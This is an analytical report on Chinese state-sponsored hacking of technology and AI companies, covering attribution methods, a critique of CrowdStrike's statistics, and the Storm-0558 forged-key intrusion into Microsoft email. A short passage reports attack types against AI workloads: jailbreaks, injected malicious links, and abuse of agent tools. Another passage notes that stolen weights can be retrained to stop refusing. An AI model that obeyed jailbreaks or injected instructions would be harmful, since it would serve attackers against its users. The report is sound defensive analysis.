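# Chinese state-sponsored hacking of AI companies and cloud services: the evidence for attribution and the lessons for defence

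## What AI companies have to lose, and how an intrusion is traced to a state

For well over a decade, American prosecutors and private security companies have accused the Chinese state of breaking into foreign computer networks to collect political, military and commercial secrets. The Chinese government denies it. Technology companies are a frequent target. CrowdStrike, an American security company, links 58% of the state-sponsored intrusions it counts at technology companies to China. An intrusion here means unauthorised access to a computer system or account, even if the intruder takes nothing. It is state-sponsored if a government body, or someone acting on the government's behalf, such as a contractor, carried it out.

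AI is now worth stealing, and this has somewhat confused the discussion of hacking. An intrusion at a technology company may have nothing to do with AI, and even at an AI company the intruder may never reach the models. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, does not require a break-in. It can be done by sending questions through the API, the interface that every customer uses, and the US government has accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this.

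### What there is to take

The most discussed asset is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored as files, and a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Whoever holds the files can run the model without its maker and can train it to stop refusing requests. Changing every password afterwards does not get the files back. But running the model also requires software that fits its design, which the maker may never have published, and enough specialised chips. A thief also learns little from the weights about how to build the next model, and the current one soon becomes outdated.

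Training code and research notes hold that missing know-how. A rival laboratory could use them to skip months of failed experiments, though they would be of little use without chips, data and engineers. Code and notes are probably harder to guard than weights, because a good idea fits on a page and a company's researchers need to read it to do their jobs.

People paste contracts, source code and draft policies into chatbots, so an intelligence service might want an AI company's customer data even if it has no interest in AI. Stolen computing power is useful mainly to someone who already has a model to train or run, and only until the owner notices the load. An API key is less useful still. The company uses this string of characters to identify which customer to bill, so a thief can use the model under that customer's name and at that customer's expense until someone cancels the key. The thief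 can then misuse the model anonymously or gather outputs to distil, but the key doesn't give access to the weights.

Intruders can also use an AI company to reach its customers' networks. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes an older case of this kind. In 2011 intruders emailed a spreadsheet about recruitment to small groups of junior staff at RSA, a security firm. One employee retrieved the message from the junk folder and opened the attachment. From that computer the intruders reached SecurID, a product that governments and businesses used to protect their logins, and a later intrusion at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin reportedly relied on what they had learned. An AI company whose assistant can read customers' email or change their code is in much the same position as RSA, and an attacker might break in only to get that access.

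### Accounts and tokens

AI companies keep much of this in cloud services, which are storage and servers rented from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The weights might sit in cloud storage, the code in an online repository and the conversations in a database. Each has a list of accounts with permission to open it. Some of these accounts belong to employees, but many belong to programs, such as the one that copies new weights to the machines serving customers, and a program cannot receive a login code by phone.

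When an employee signs in, an identity service checks the password and usually a second factor, such as that code. It then issues an access token, a digital pass that records whose account it is, what the account may do and when the pass expires. The service signs the token with a secret key. The storage system then checks the token instead of the password. An attacker who copies a token from a laptop can therefore use the account without the password or second factor until the token expires. An attacker who obtains the signing key can make tokens for other people's accounts.

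Tokens also make the investigator's job harder. An intruder with a valid token may not need to install malicious software. In that case, the remaining evidence is a log entry showing that a genuine account opened a file from an unfamiliar address, if anyone kept the log. Most methods for identifying attackers were developed for malicious software and the servers that control it, so investigators have less evidence to analyse.

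### What attribution claims

Attribution is a judgement, with a stated level of confidence, about who carried out an intrusion and for whom. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, defines it similarly in its lexicon *Cyber Threats to Elections*, to include both the perpetrators and the sponsors of an operation.

The same lexicon defines terms for what happened in an intrusion, which analysts have to establish before they can say who did it. A hacker who has "targeted" a company has made some attempt against it, successful or not. A "compromised" system is one where the hacker gained unauthorised access or planted malicious software, though ODNI also counts a machine that only connected to a malicious address. ODNI reserves "exploited" for systems where the hacker then did something further, such as collecting data.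 Hackers compromise more systems than they exploit, partly because tools automate the first stage. The number of companies targeted can therefore be far larger than the number that had data stolen.

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into a technical level (how the intrusion worked), an operational level (what kind of attacker and campaign lay behind it) and a strategic level (who was responsible, and why). Uncertainty tends to grow from the first level to the last, because log files can show how someone got in but seldom show a motive. When reading public accusations, it is easier to divide attribution into three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: first that several intrusions belong together, then that they come from a particular country, and finally that a particular agency or person was behind them.

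### Grouping intrusions into a cluster

Investigators start from indicators of compromise, which are signs that a system has been broken into. An indicator can be an internet address, a domain name or a hash, a short signature that is always the same for the same file. It can also be a pattern of behaviour, such as sending a certain style of email to junior staff and then connecting remotely to other machines. When enough indicators recur, analysts group the intrusions into an activity cluster based on shared tools, infrastructure or targets, before anyone knows who is behind them. Google labels its clusters UNC, for "uncategorised", plus a number.

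Shared malware is good evidence when the code is rare. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, also wrote a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared key modules and the code did not circulate widely. Widely used tools are much weaker evidence. The security company FireEye described "digital quartermasters", suppliers that equip several hacking groups with the same software. An analyst who relied on the software alone would mistake a supplier's clients for a single group.

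Infrastructure has a similar weakness. Attackers reuse servers to save money, and companies that rent out servers hold registration and login records for them. But many attackers connect through an obfuscation network, a chain of hijacked routers and rented servers that hides where they are. If two groups use the same chain, the same addresses will appear in their victims' logs. The security company TrendAI warns that one indicator is never enough for attribution and several may not be, since anyone can reuse infrastructure, buy malware or copy a lure.

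TrendAI uses the Diamond Model, in which analysts consider the adversary, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victims together. The company then scores the evidence to arrive at a confidence level, which makes analysts with different backgrounds more consistent. Rid and Buchanan are wary of the model's mathematical side, which they think may imply more precision than the evidence has. Both points seem right, because analysts can follow the same procedure and still identify the wrong culprit.

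### Why one group has nine names

In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against two alleged members of a hacking group called APT27. It gave eight other names that security researchers use for the group: Threat Group 3390, Bronze Union, Emissary Panda, Lucky Mouse, Iron Tiger, UTA0178, UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon.

Security companies use different names for Chinese hacking groups partly because of branding. CrowdStrike calls them Pandas and Microsoft calls them Typhoons, so those names attribute a group to China, whereas a UNC number does not. More importantly, each company sees only part of the activity, mostly on its own customers' networks, and decides for itself which activity to group together. Rid and Buchanan found that methods for grouping activity varied between firms and agencies, so one team could judge a campaign to be larger or smaller than another team did.

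A list of aliases like the Justice Department's is best read as a list of overlapping clusters of intrusions. Suppose one company has grouped intrusions one to six, and another has grouped four to nine. A journalist may reasonably write that the first cluster is "also known as" the second because they overlap, but evidence from intrusion nine cannot be applied to the first company's cluster unless someone shows that all nine intrusions belong together.

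Groups also change. After the security company Mandiant published a detailed report in 2013 on a Chinese group it called APT1, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its normal level until nearly 160 days after the exposure. If a group comes back with new servers and software, analysts have to decide again whether it is the same one. ODNI advises its writers to replace "advanced persistent threat", the source of the APT labels, with "intrusion set", a group of incidents with similar actors, methods or signatures. An intrusion set is close to what this report calls an activity cluster.

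### Linking the cluster to a country

Hackers' working hours are a common clue in attribution. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies in Pennsylvania. According to the indictment, the officers set their control servers to check for instructions only at certain times and switched them off over lunch, overnight and at weekends, a schedule that matched office hours in Shanghai. The match is suggestive, but Singapore, Taipei, Manila and Perth are in the same time zone, and Rid and Buchanan note that such patterns are easy to fake.

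Attackers can fake language clues too. In 2014 the Russian security company Kaspersky examined a spying program called Careto, which had control servers in countries including Malaysia, Austria and the Czech Republic. The developers' machines had Spanish settings, and the code contained Spanish slang that Kaspersky thought a foreigner would be unlikely to use. This was decent evidence that the developers spoke Spanish, but it didn't identify their country, since people speak Spanish in about twenty countries. Chinese text in malware also leaves the country uncertain, though less so.

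The choice of targets can narrow the list of suspects. Stolen credit cards suggest criminals, product designs suggest a country that engages in economic espionage, and papers on military strategy suggest an intelligence agency. This clue is weaker for AI companies, because criminals, commercial rivals and several governments would all want a leading model. The reasoning can also become circular. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts may interpret evidence according to what they and their managers expect. An analyst who believes that China steals technology will be inclined to attribute the next technology theft to China.

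Some attackers plant false clues, a tactic intelligence officers call a false flag. According to The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, the aim may be more to make the public doubt the attribution, and so weaken the will to respond, than to fool intelligence services, which have other sources. Attackers' carelessness probably shapes the public record more than false flags do. In the cases Rid and Buchanan studied, the most convincing published evidence came from operators who made mistakes or did not consider what traces they were leaving. Any count of solved cases will miss careful attackers, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

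Security companies often stop at this point and describe a cluster as "China-nexus". The label means that the company links the activity to China, but not necessarily that the government ordered it.

### Linking it to an agency or a person

Three Chinese institutions recur in the cases. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence service, responsible for foreign espionage and counter-intelligence. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces and has its own hacking units. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) runs the police. Private contractors work for these bodies or sell to them.

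Investigators usually have to identify a person before they can name the unit behind an intrusion. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at CrowdStrike, was tracking a hacker known as "cpyy". Registration data connected the handle to Chen Ping. Hartley then found Chen's online photo album, where a folder called "office" contained pictures of military hats and a building. He matched the building to the Shanghai headquarters of PLA Unit 61486. Rid and Buchanan find the case convincing because several sources support the same conclusion. They also report that FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research that relies on online personas.

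Court records can add evidence that no private company could get. In the APT27 case, the Justice Department alleges that the servers used to break into the US Treasury in late 2024 belonged to an account that Yin Kecheng, a defendant, had set up with his associates. This ties a named man to a specific intrusion, which is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between two pieces of malware. But Yin was at large when prosecutors announced the charges, and no court had tested the allegations. Prosecutors also tend to withhold technical detail. The 2014 indictment of the five officers contained less of it than Mandiant's report on the same PLA unit fifteen months earlier.

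Governments may withhold secret intelligence, which often settles the question of who was responsible. When American officials investigated a large set of intrusions in the late 1990s, code-named Moonlight Maze, they combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead pictures of suspect buildings to see whether communications equipment had recently appeared. This let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Such evidence can make a government's attribution better founded than a company's, but also harder to verify, because outsiders cannot check it.

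### Contractors and the i-Soon leak

In 2024 someone leaked a large collection of internal documents from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, online. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that the documents showed in detail how the Chinese authorities watched dissidents overseas, hacked other countries and promoted favourable narratives on social media. This evidence is unusual because it comes from inside the contractor rather than from a victim's network.

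A year later the Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two MPS officers. Prosecutors say the company billed the two ministries roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The ministries ordered some of the intrusions. In other cases i-Soon hacked on its own initiative and then sold, or tried to sell, the data to at least 43 MSS and MPS bureaus across China. The two APT27 defendants allegedly worked in a similar way, stealing data first and looking for buyers afterwards, and only some of their customers had connections to the Chinese government or military.

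An investigator could correctly identify the person who carried out an intrusion and still not know whether a ministry had asked for it, bought the results later or never heard of it. The first case is clearly state-sponsored and the third is not, while the second depends on how the term is defined. The choice of victim does not settle the question either, because some contractors, according to the Justice Department, searched widely for vulnerable computers and only then looked for something to sell.

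### What "high confidence" means

Analysts grade their attributions as low, moderate or high confidence. *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, from the American non-profit Center for Internet Security, defines these grades. High confidence means good information from multiple sources, most or all of them trustworthy, with little or no conflict between them. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher grade; the sources may, for instance, disagree. Low confidence generally means the evidence is thin, fragmentary or doubtful. The security company Sophos defines high confidence similarly but also requires analysts to have considered alternatives and found little potential for deception. Both organisations caution that a high-confidence judgement can be wrong.

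A confidence level describes the evidence behind a judgement, not the probability that the judgement is true. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* gives American intelligence analysts a fixed scale for probability, on which "likely" means 55 to 80% and "almost certain" means 95 to 99%. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. However, American agencies have disagreed for years about how to set confidence levels. Private companies can choose their own criteria, so the same evidence may lead to "high" confidence at one firm and "moderate" at another.

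A confidence level also applies only to the claim it is attached to. A company might have high confidence that twelve intrusions belong to one cluster, moderate confidence that the operators are in China, and no settled view on whether the MSS is paying them.

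## CrowdStrike's count: China's share of state-sponsored intrusions at technology companies

A CrowdStrike (2026) report on threats to the technology sector, released in June 2026, found that China-nexus groups accounted for more than 58% of "state-sponsored targeted intrusions" against the sector between 1 April 2025 and 31 March 2026. The percentage covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike had judged to be the work of a state, so it excludes criminal break-ins, which are common at technology companies.

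The sector is also broad. According to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026), it includes companies that research, develop or distribute computer hardware, semiconductors and software, as well as IT services and consulting firms. It therefore covers laptop wholesalers as well as, presumably, AI companies such as OpenAI. CrowdStrike did not name any of the targeted companies, and its blog post and press release do not give the number of intrusions behind the percentage or a separate figure for AI companies. China's share of state-sponsored intrusions at AI companies could therefore be well above or well below 58%.

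### What the five groups did

CrowdStrike names five Chinese groups that targeted technology companies more than any other industry: Murky Panda, Mustang Panda, Overcast Panda, Sunrise Panda and Warp Panda. Its blog post gives examples for only three of them.

Sunrise Panda targeted technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, particularly their mail systems, which CrowdStrike thinks may give access to government communications. Warp Panda repeatedly exploited software vulnerabilities at North American technology companies and then kept its access. Murky Panda tried a few common passwords on a large number of accounts, a technique called password spraying, against more than 340 organisations. Most were American, and technology companies were among the most affected.

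CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, adds a little about the other two groups. One chapter is about Overcast Panda's "close access operations", in which someone gets physically near the target's computers. The report's world map shows Mustang Panda in four regions, and lists government among its targets in three of them and technology in only one. This is slightly surprising for a group that supposedly prefers technology companies, though the map covers a somewhat different period.

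CrowdStrike suggests a specific purpose only for Sunrise Panda, which seems to have targeted the technology company to reach somebody else's email. It also notes that Chinese groups in general want access to technology companies' customers, much like the intruders who used RSA to reach Lockheed Martin. Such an intrusion counts towards the 58% even if the victim has nothing to do with AI and the intruder isn't after the victim's own secrets.

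### How "likely" turned into "stealing"

In the blog post, CrowdStrike argues that China wants technological self-sufficiency and an advantage in key emerging technologies, "so AI capabilities are likely a high-value target". This inference from China's motives may well be right, but CrowdStrike doesn't support it there with a case of a Chinese group taking a model, training code or AI research.

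The headline of the 9 June press release, "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", omits "likely" and presents the theft as completed. In the text below it, CrowdStrike (2026) writes only that Chinese groups are escalating their espionage in order to steal AI capabilities and intellectual property, which is a claim about intent. The press release is also less precise about Murky Panda. According to the blog post, the group attacked more than 340 "primarily" American organisations, whereas the press release describes a campaign that "impacted" more than 340 American ones. The group tried passwords on organisations' accounts, but neither document gives the number of organisations where a password worked.

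News outlets reported the claim differently. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) kept the word "likely". CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, wrote that the Chinese threat was greatest in the "artificial intelligence (AI) and intellectual property (IP) sectors", although CrowdStrike had not ranked parts of the technology sector. The Washington Times (2026) went furthest, attaching the 58% to attacks "especially seeking access to targeted AI assets" and stating as fact that the five groups "are stealing valuable AI technology". Someone who read only that article would reasonably conclude that CrowdStrike had counted thefts of AI.

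Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, described a threat to both the leading AI laboratories and smaller developers of specialised models, according to Claims Journal. He may know of cases that he cannot discuss, but this is an expert's opinion, and the 58% figure doesn't test it. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the report a smear and said that China opposes hacking.

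Most of the attacks on AI tools that CrowdStrike has described in detail were carried out by North Koreans or criminals. In early 2026 a North Korean group, Famous Chollima, targeted cryptocurrency companies with software projects that ran malicious code when developers opened them in an AI-based programming tool. In June another North Korean group, Stardust Chollima, slipped malicious code into at least 131 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI applications. In May an intruder, probably a criminal, used a stolen cloud identity to send hundreds of thousands of requests to AI models at the victim's expense.

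None of this rules out Chinese groups hacking AI companies. A company whose model weights were stolen would probably not want its security supplier to publicise the theft, and spies have more reason than thieves to avoid detection.

### Why 58% and 47% do not fit together

In the technology report, CrowdStrike also attributes 47% of all state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against the sector to Famous Chollima alone, which seems to contradict the first percentage. In these operations, also called interactive, a person gives commands inside the victim's network, as opposed to malicious software running by itself. Famous Chollima's members often get in by being hired for remote IT jobs under false identities, and the money they earn goes to the North Korean government.

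China's 58% and the 47% for Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, add up to 105%. Since CrowdStrike does not attribute the same intrusion to both a Chinese group and a North Korean one, the two numbers cannot be shares of the same total.

One possible explanation is that CrowdStrike left Famous Chollima out of the total behind the 58%. CrowdStrike openly does this in one calculation about universities, on the grounds that the group is opportunistic about which sectors it hits. Alternatively, "targeted intrusions" could include automated activity with no person at a keyboard, and Chinese groups might do relatively more of that. The blog post and the press release don't settle the question.

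CrowdStrike's figures for hands-on operations against technology companies imply that China was behind at most about 19% of them. CrowdStrike attributes 65% to criminals, so states were behind at most 35%. Famous Chollima's 47% of that comes to about 16% of the total, which leaves at most about 19% for all other state groups, including the Chinese, Russian, Iranian and other North Korean ones. If CrowdStrike's 58% figure for China leaves out Famous Chollima but otherwise covers the same set of intrusions, China's share of the total would be 58% of that 19%, or about 11%.

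By CrowdStrike's figures, a technology company that found an intruder in its network was at least three times as likely to be dealing with a criminal as with a Chinese state hacker. But frequency is a poor guide to damage, because a spy who steals a chip design might do more harm than a ransomware gang that stops the designer's work for a week.

The Threat Hunting Report also gives figures for technology companies. The period it covers overlaps with the technology report's by nine months, but the balance between state and criminal intrusions is reversed. The table compares the two reports, and its last two rows are derived from the rows above them.

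| Intrusions at technology companies | Technology report, April 2025 to March 2026 | Threat Hunting Report, July 2025 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the figures cover | Hands-on intrusions | Hands-on intrusions and automated attacks |
| Criminals | 65% | 41% |
| States | At most 35% | 59% |
| Famous Chollima's share of state intrusions | 47% | 55% |
| Famous Chollima's share of all intrusions | About 16% | About 32% |
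| All other state groups, China's included | At most 19% | At most 27% |

A three-month difference can hardly explain a jump in the state share from 35% to 59%. The more likely cause is that CrowdStrike changed its count to include automated attacks, although it isn't obvious why that would raise the state share, since criminals automate too.

In the later count, China cannot have been behind most of the state-sponsored intrusions at technology companies, because the North Korean group Famous Chollima accounted for 55% of them. China's share was therefore at most 45%. The five most active attackers on the sector were two North Korean groups and three criminal ones. China's total could still be large, because it has many groups whose intrusions could add up even though none ranked in the top five.

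This report also contains an error or an unstated change of base. CrowdStrike states that Famous Chollima accounted for 44% of all intrusions at technology companies, but its other figures imply about 32% (55% of 59%). The 44% may be a mistake, as the same number appears elsewhere in the report in the split between states and criminals across all industries.

The scale on one of the report's charts runs to 1,250 for the most targeted sector, which suggests somewhat more than a thousand intrusions at technology companies in the year. States would then have been behind 600 or 700 of them, and state groups other than Famous Chollima together behind roughly 300 at most. These estimates come from a chart axis and could be some way off, but they suggest that China's share is based on hundreds of cases, perhaps fewer.

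### Whether the threat is growing

CrowdStrike announced the 58% figure without an equivalent for the previous year, so it does not show a trend by itself. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* found that "cloud-conscious" intrusions, in which the intruder knowingly uses the features of a cloud service, rose by 266% among state-linked groups in 2025. Among all attackers, including criminals, they rose by 37%.

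A rise of 266% means 3.66 times as many intrusions, but it is hard to interpret without the starting number. It could be a rise from 50 to 183 or from 500 to 1,830. The figure also covers every state and every industry. CrowdStrike illustrates it with Murky Panda, which abused trusted connections between organisations, and Cozy Bear, a Russian group. The figure is decent evidence that state hackers are moving into the cloud, but it doesn't measure China's share of that activity.

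CrowdStrike also recorded a 38% rise in Chinese activity in 2025. It highlights increases in logistics (85%), telecommunications (30%) and financial services (20%), but gives no figure for technology. Activity by Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, doubled over the same year, so China's share of all state hacking could have fallen even though Chinese groups were more active.

In the year to June 2026, CrowdStrike found about 4% more intrusions overall and 5% more at technology companies, compared with an overall increase of 27% in the previous edition of its report. CrowdStrike says growth slowed because attackers now put more effort into complex campaigns and less into crude, high-volume attacks.

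That may be so, but this was also the edition in which CrowdStrike began to include automated attacks. If its analysts recounted the previous year in the same way, the 4% increase is a fair comparison. If they did not, the count rose only 4% even with a new category of attacks, which would mean that hands-on intrusions fell. Either way, there is reasonable evidence that Chinese hacking in general increased in 2025, but little evidence that it is growing quickly at technology companies.

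### What CrowdStrike can and cannot see

CrowdStrike gets most of its data from its customers' systems. In 2025, 55% of the hands-on intrusions it recorded were in North America. American companies attract a lot of hackers, but they also buy a lot of American security software, and the data doesn't show how much each contributes to that figure.

The customer base also determines which states appear in the count. CrowdStrike has animal names for hacking groups from fifteen countries, including Georgia, Colombia and South Korea, but none for groups from the United States, Britain or Israel. An American security company is unlikely to find American spies on its customers' networks, and a Chinese technology company that they had hacked would be unlikely to be a customer, so the omission is not necessarily favouritism. "58% of state-sponsored intrusions" therefore means 58% of intrusions by the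 states that hack CrowdStrike's customers. China's share of all state hacking would be lower, by an unknown amount.

CrowdStrike's data omits some intrusions even at its own customers. Most security software cannot run on routers, firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, and 40% of the vulnerabilities that Chinese groups exploited in 2025 were in such devices. An intruder who stayed on one might go unnoticed for years, which would make the 58% figure for China's share too low. Familiarity pushes the figure up, because analysts who have followed Chinese groups for a decade will recognise their tools faster than those of a country they seldom study.

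CrowdStrike also sees intrusions that it cannot attribute. It tracks more than 290 named groups and more than 150 active clusters that do not yet meet its standard for a name. If, for example, it had attributed 100 intrusions to states, 58 of them to China, and another 40 were state-sponsored but unattributed, China's true share would be between 41% (if it was behind none of the 40) and 70% (if it was behind all of them). The actual number of unattributed cases at technology companies could be much smaller, but CrowdStrike doesn't give it in the blog post or the press release.

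China's share also depends on the unit counted. Murky Panda's password spraying could count as one campaign, as more than 340 attempted intrusions, or as the number of intrusions that succeeded. If the totals are in the hundreds, the choice could change the share by many percentage points.

Finally, CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it counts, and its blog post ends with the offer of a free trial. It also has a commercial interest in linking Chinese espionage to AI, the subject that most excites its customers and investors. That interest probably affected the press release's headline more than the count itself. CrowdStrike would have been unlikely to publish a North Korean group's 47% in the same report if it wanted to inflate the Chinese threat.

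### How far Mandiant and Microsoft agree

Despite these problems, little better public data exists. CrowdStrike's analysts watch many networks directly and send customers more than 36,000 alerts a year. Academics have nothing comparable, and intelligence agencies publish little of what they see. The volume of alerts means that CrowdStrike is counting what it observed rather than repeating press reports, but it does not make the sample representative. The best check is to compare its count with those of companies that have different customers and methods.

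Google-owned Mandiant investigates break-ins after they happen. Its annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (Mandiant, 2026), draws on more than 500,000 hours of these investigations in 2025. High-tech companies were the most frequent victims, at 17% of investigations, ahead of finance at 14.6%. Technology also ranks first in CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report*, with 23% of hands-on intrusions.

CrowdStrike has ranked technology as the most targeted industry for nine years in a row, but finance led Mandiant's list in 2023 and 2024. Labelling may explain part of the difference. Mandiant normally assigns each victim to one industry and counts a cryptocurrency exchange as finance, although it is arguably a technology company too. North Korean groups attack many cryptocurrency companies, so this choice could change both the ranking of industries and the mix of attackers within them.

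Mandiant does not break down its industry figures by the attacker's country, so it has no figure directly comparable to CrowdStrike's 58%. But it names three espionage groups, two of them linked to China, that broke into service providers to steal their customers' data. This supports CrowdStrike's point that attackers often use technology companies to reach other organisations.

Even a percentage from Mandiant might not have been comparable with CrowdStrike's, because the two companies would be counting different clusters. One of the groups that attacked service providers was a suspected UNC5221 cluster. The Justice Department lists UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon as names for the same group, but Mandiant notes that Google does not currently consider them the same.

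A count can miss intrusions that have not yet been detected. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated, the median time to detection was 14 days overall but 122 days for espionage. Many of the spies who entered technology companies in early 2026 would therefore still have been undetected when the period covered by CrowdStrike's count ended in March.

Microsoft sees a different group of organisations again, because so many use its email, its cloud and Windows. Its 2025 report covers July 2024 to June 2025. Rowe's *Digital report* quotes Microsoft as writing that "the breadth and scale of Chinese targeting operations continue to stand out" from those of other states, with an emphasis on espionage and proprietary information. A summary by Practical 365, a site for people who run Microsoft systems, lists IT first among China's main targets, followed by telecommunications, government, defence and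 non-governmental organisations.

Microsoft agrees with CrowdStrike that China is the leading state in cyber espionage and that it is interested in technology companies. The two findings aren't fully independent, since security companies read one another's reports and share some customers. Still, it would be strange for both companies to single out China if another state were far more active against their customers. China is probably the main espionage threat to technology companies, at least in the West and its allies, but its exact share of state-sponsored intrusions is much less certain.

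Espionage also makes up a small share of Microsoft's total, because that total includes criminal attacks. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that at least 52% of attacks with a known motive were for financial gain and only 4% were purely for espionage. Mandiant found attempts to make money in 30% of its 2025 investigations. The difference is probably largely because companies hire Mandiant for serious and puzzling break-ins, whereas Microsoft also sees a lot of ordinary crime.

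The latest edition (Microsoft, 2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026 and draws on more than 165 trillion security signals a day. One of its rankings groups state-sponsored attacks by the victim's country, and Britain came first in Europe (Collins, 2026). This ranking also depends on Microsoft's customer base, because Microsoft can count more attacks in countries where it has more customers.

The 2026 edition does break down attacks on AI systems, which the CrowdStrike announcements do not. In a digest of the report, Microsoft (2026) lists four techniques that made up about 90% of the attack activity it observed against AI workloads on Azure, its cloud service. Injecting malicious links accounted for 52%, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) for 16%, abuse of the tools and agents connected to a model for 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials for 10%. Only the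 last much resembles the intrusions in CrowdStrike's count, and the breakdown doesn't show how many of the attackers were Chinese or worked for any state.

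## Storm-0558: forged access to Microsoft's cloud email, 2023

The 2023 break-in at Microsoft let a group that Microsoft called Storm-0558 read email at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts, though it would count as only one intrusion at one technology company in a tally like CrowdStrike's. These figures for organisations and accounts come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

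The victims included Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, and Nicholas Burns, then ambassador to China. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They seem to have wanted information on American policy towards China, and nothing in the Board's review concerns AI. They had one of Microsoft's signing keys, so they could read the emails without tricking the victims, breaking into their networks, or needing their passwords and second factors.

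### What a stolen signing key can do

An identity service signs access tokens with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key that mail servers use to check the signature. As Microsoft (2023) explained after the intrusion, a mail server accepts any token that passes this check. A valid signature proves that whoever made the token had the private key, but not that the identity service made it. A thief with a copy of the private key can therefore write a customer's name into a token, sign it and open the customer's mailbox without logging in.

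Cloud companies limit this danger by rotating keys, which means replacing them regularly and rejecting tokens signed with the old ones. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts, but its staff still rotated the keys for consumer accounts by hand. After a major outage connected with manual rotation in 2021, they stopped rotating the consumer keys and had no alarm for ageing ones. Storm-0558's key dated from 2016. Microsoft should have retired it in March 2021, but it still worked in May 2023.

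### Why business email accepted a consumer key

Even so, the key should not have worked against a government department. Microsoft has one identity system for consumer services such as Outlook.com and another, now called Entra ID, for organisations, and each has its own signing keys.

In September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems in one place, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. A program that received a token now had to check both that the signature was valid and that the key was allowed to sign tokens for that kind of account. Microsoft gave developers a code library that checked the signature, but left the second check to them and explained it in the documentation.

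The developers of Microsoft's mail system moved to the shared list in 2022 and assumed that the library did both checks. As a result, the system accepted requests for business email that used tokens signed with a consumer key, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). Microsoft doesn't know how Storm-0558 discovered this, but speculates that it was by trial and error.

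With the key, the intruders could now open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded that the key could also sign tokens for many other types of application. Microsoft is confident that the intruders used it only for email, and believes they chose their targets selectively, partly to avoid detection.

### How the State Department noticed

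On 15 June 2023 the State Department's security team noticed something odd in the department's mail systems. The next day a rule the team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. The team had three years' experience of unusual mailbox access and knew which programs normally opened the department's mail, so the rule could flag departures from that pattern. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft.

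Microsoft supplied that log only with a premium service, which few if any of the other victims had bought. Microsoft later turned on the fuller logging for them, but it recorded only activity from then on. The Commerce Department therefore had to rely on what Microsoft told it. Microsoft first dated the intrusion there to 21 June, but later produced logs that showed access on 6 June.

Customers who bought the log also had to analyse it. The Board heard that few organisations did so in detail and that small ones would struggle to. But CISA, the American cyber defence agency, imitated the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. A capable team could therefore have caught them with the log, but would have had almost no chance without it.

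Microsoft needed another ten days to work out what had happened. It first assumed that the intruders were stealing genuine tokens from infected devices, and British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices on its advice. On 26 June, Microsoft discovered that the tokens were signed with the consumer key. This made the forgeries easy to find, because no Microsoft system signs business tokens with a consumer key.

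The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, before this discovery. Microsoft's own dates are more plausible. Microsoft says it blocked tokens signed with the key in Outlook's web version on 27 June and finished replacing the key on 29 June. The earliest known access was on 15 May, but the intrusion may have begun earlier because the standard logs went back only 30 days.

### How firm the link to China is

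Microsoft attributed the intrusion to Storm-0558 because it recognised the group's servers and methods. It had high confidence that Storm-0558 was a distinct group, but only moderate confidence that the group was based in China. Its published evidence included the group's working hours, 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Chinese time, Monday to Friday, which suggest a base in China but do not prove it.

The choice of targets is better evidence. Storm-0558 had previously targeted diplomats and people connected to Taiwan and the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. In 2023 its victims included State Department staff who were preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing. Few governments other than China's would have had the same interest in all of these people, although others would also have wanted to read the State Department emails.

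The Board is less cautious, and describes the group as affiliated with the People's Republic of China without giving a confidence level. Its quotation from Microsoft's assessment starts just after the words "moderate confidence", so the only confidence level it includes is Microsoft's high confidence that the group is distinct.

The Board may well have had good reasons for linking the group to China. It took evidence from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, and the FBI had analysed a disk image from an American server that the intruders had rented. But the Board cites an anonymised source and a Microsoft blog post for the link, which give outsiders little to check.

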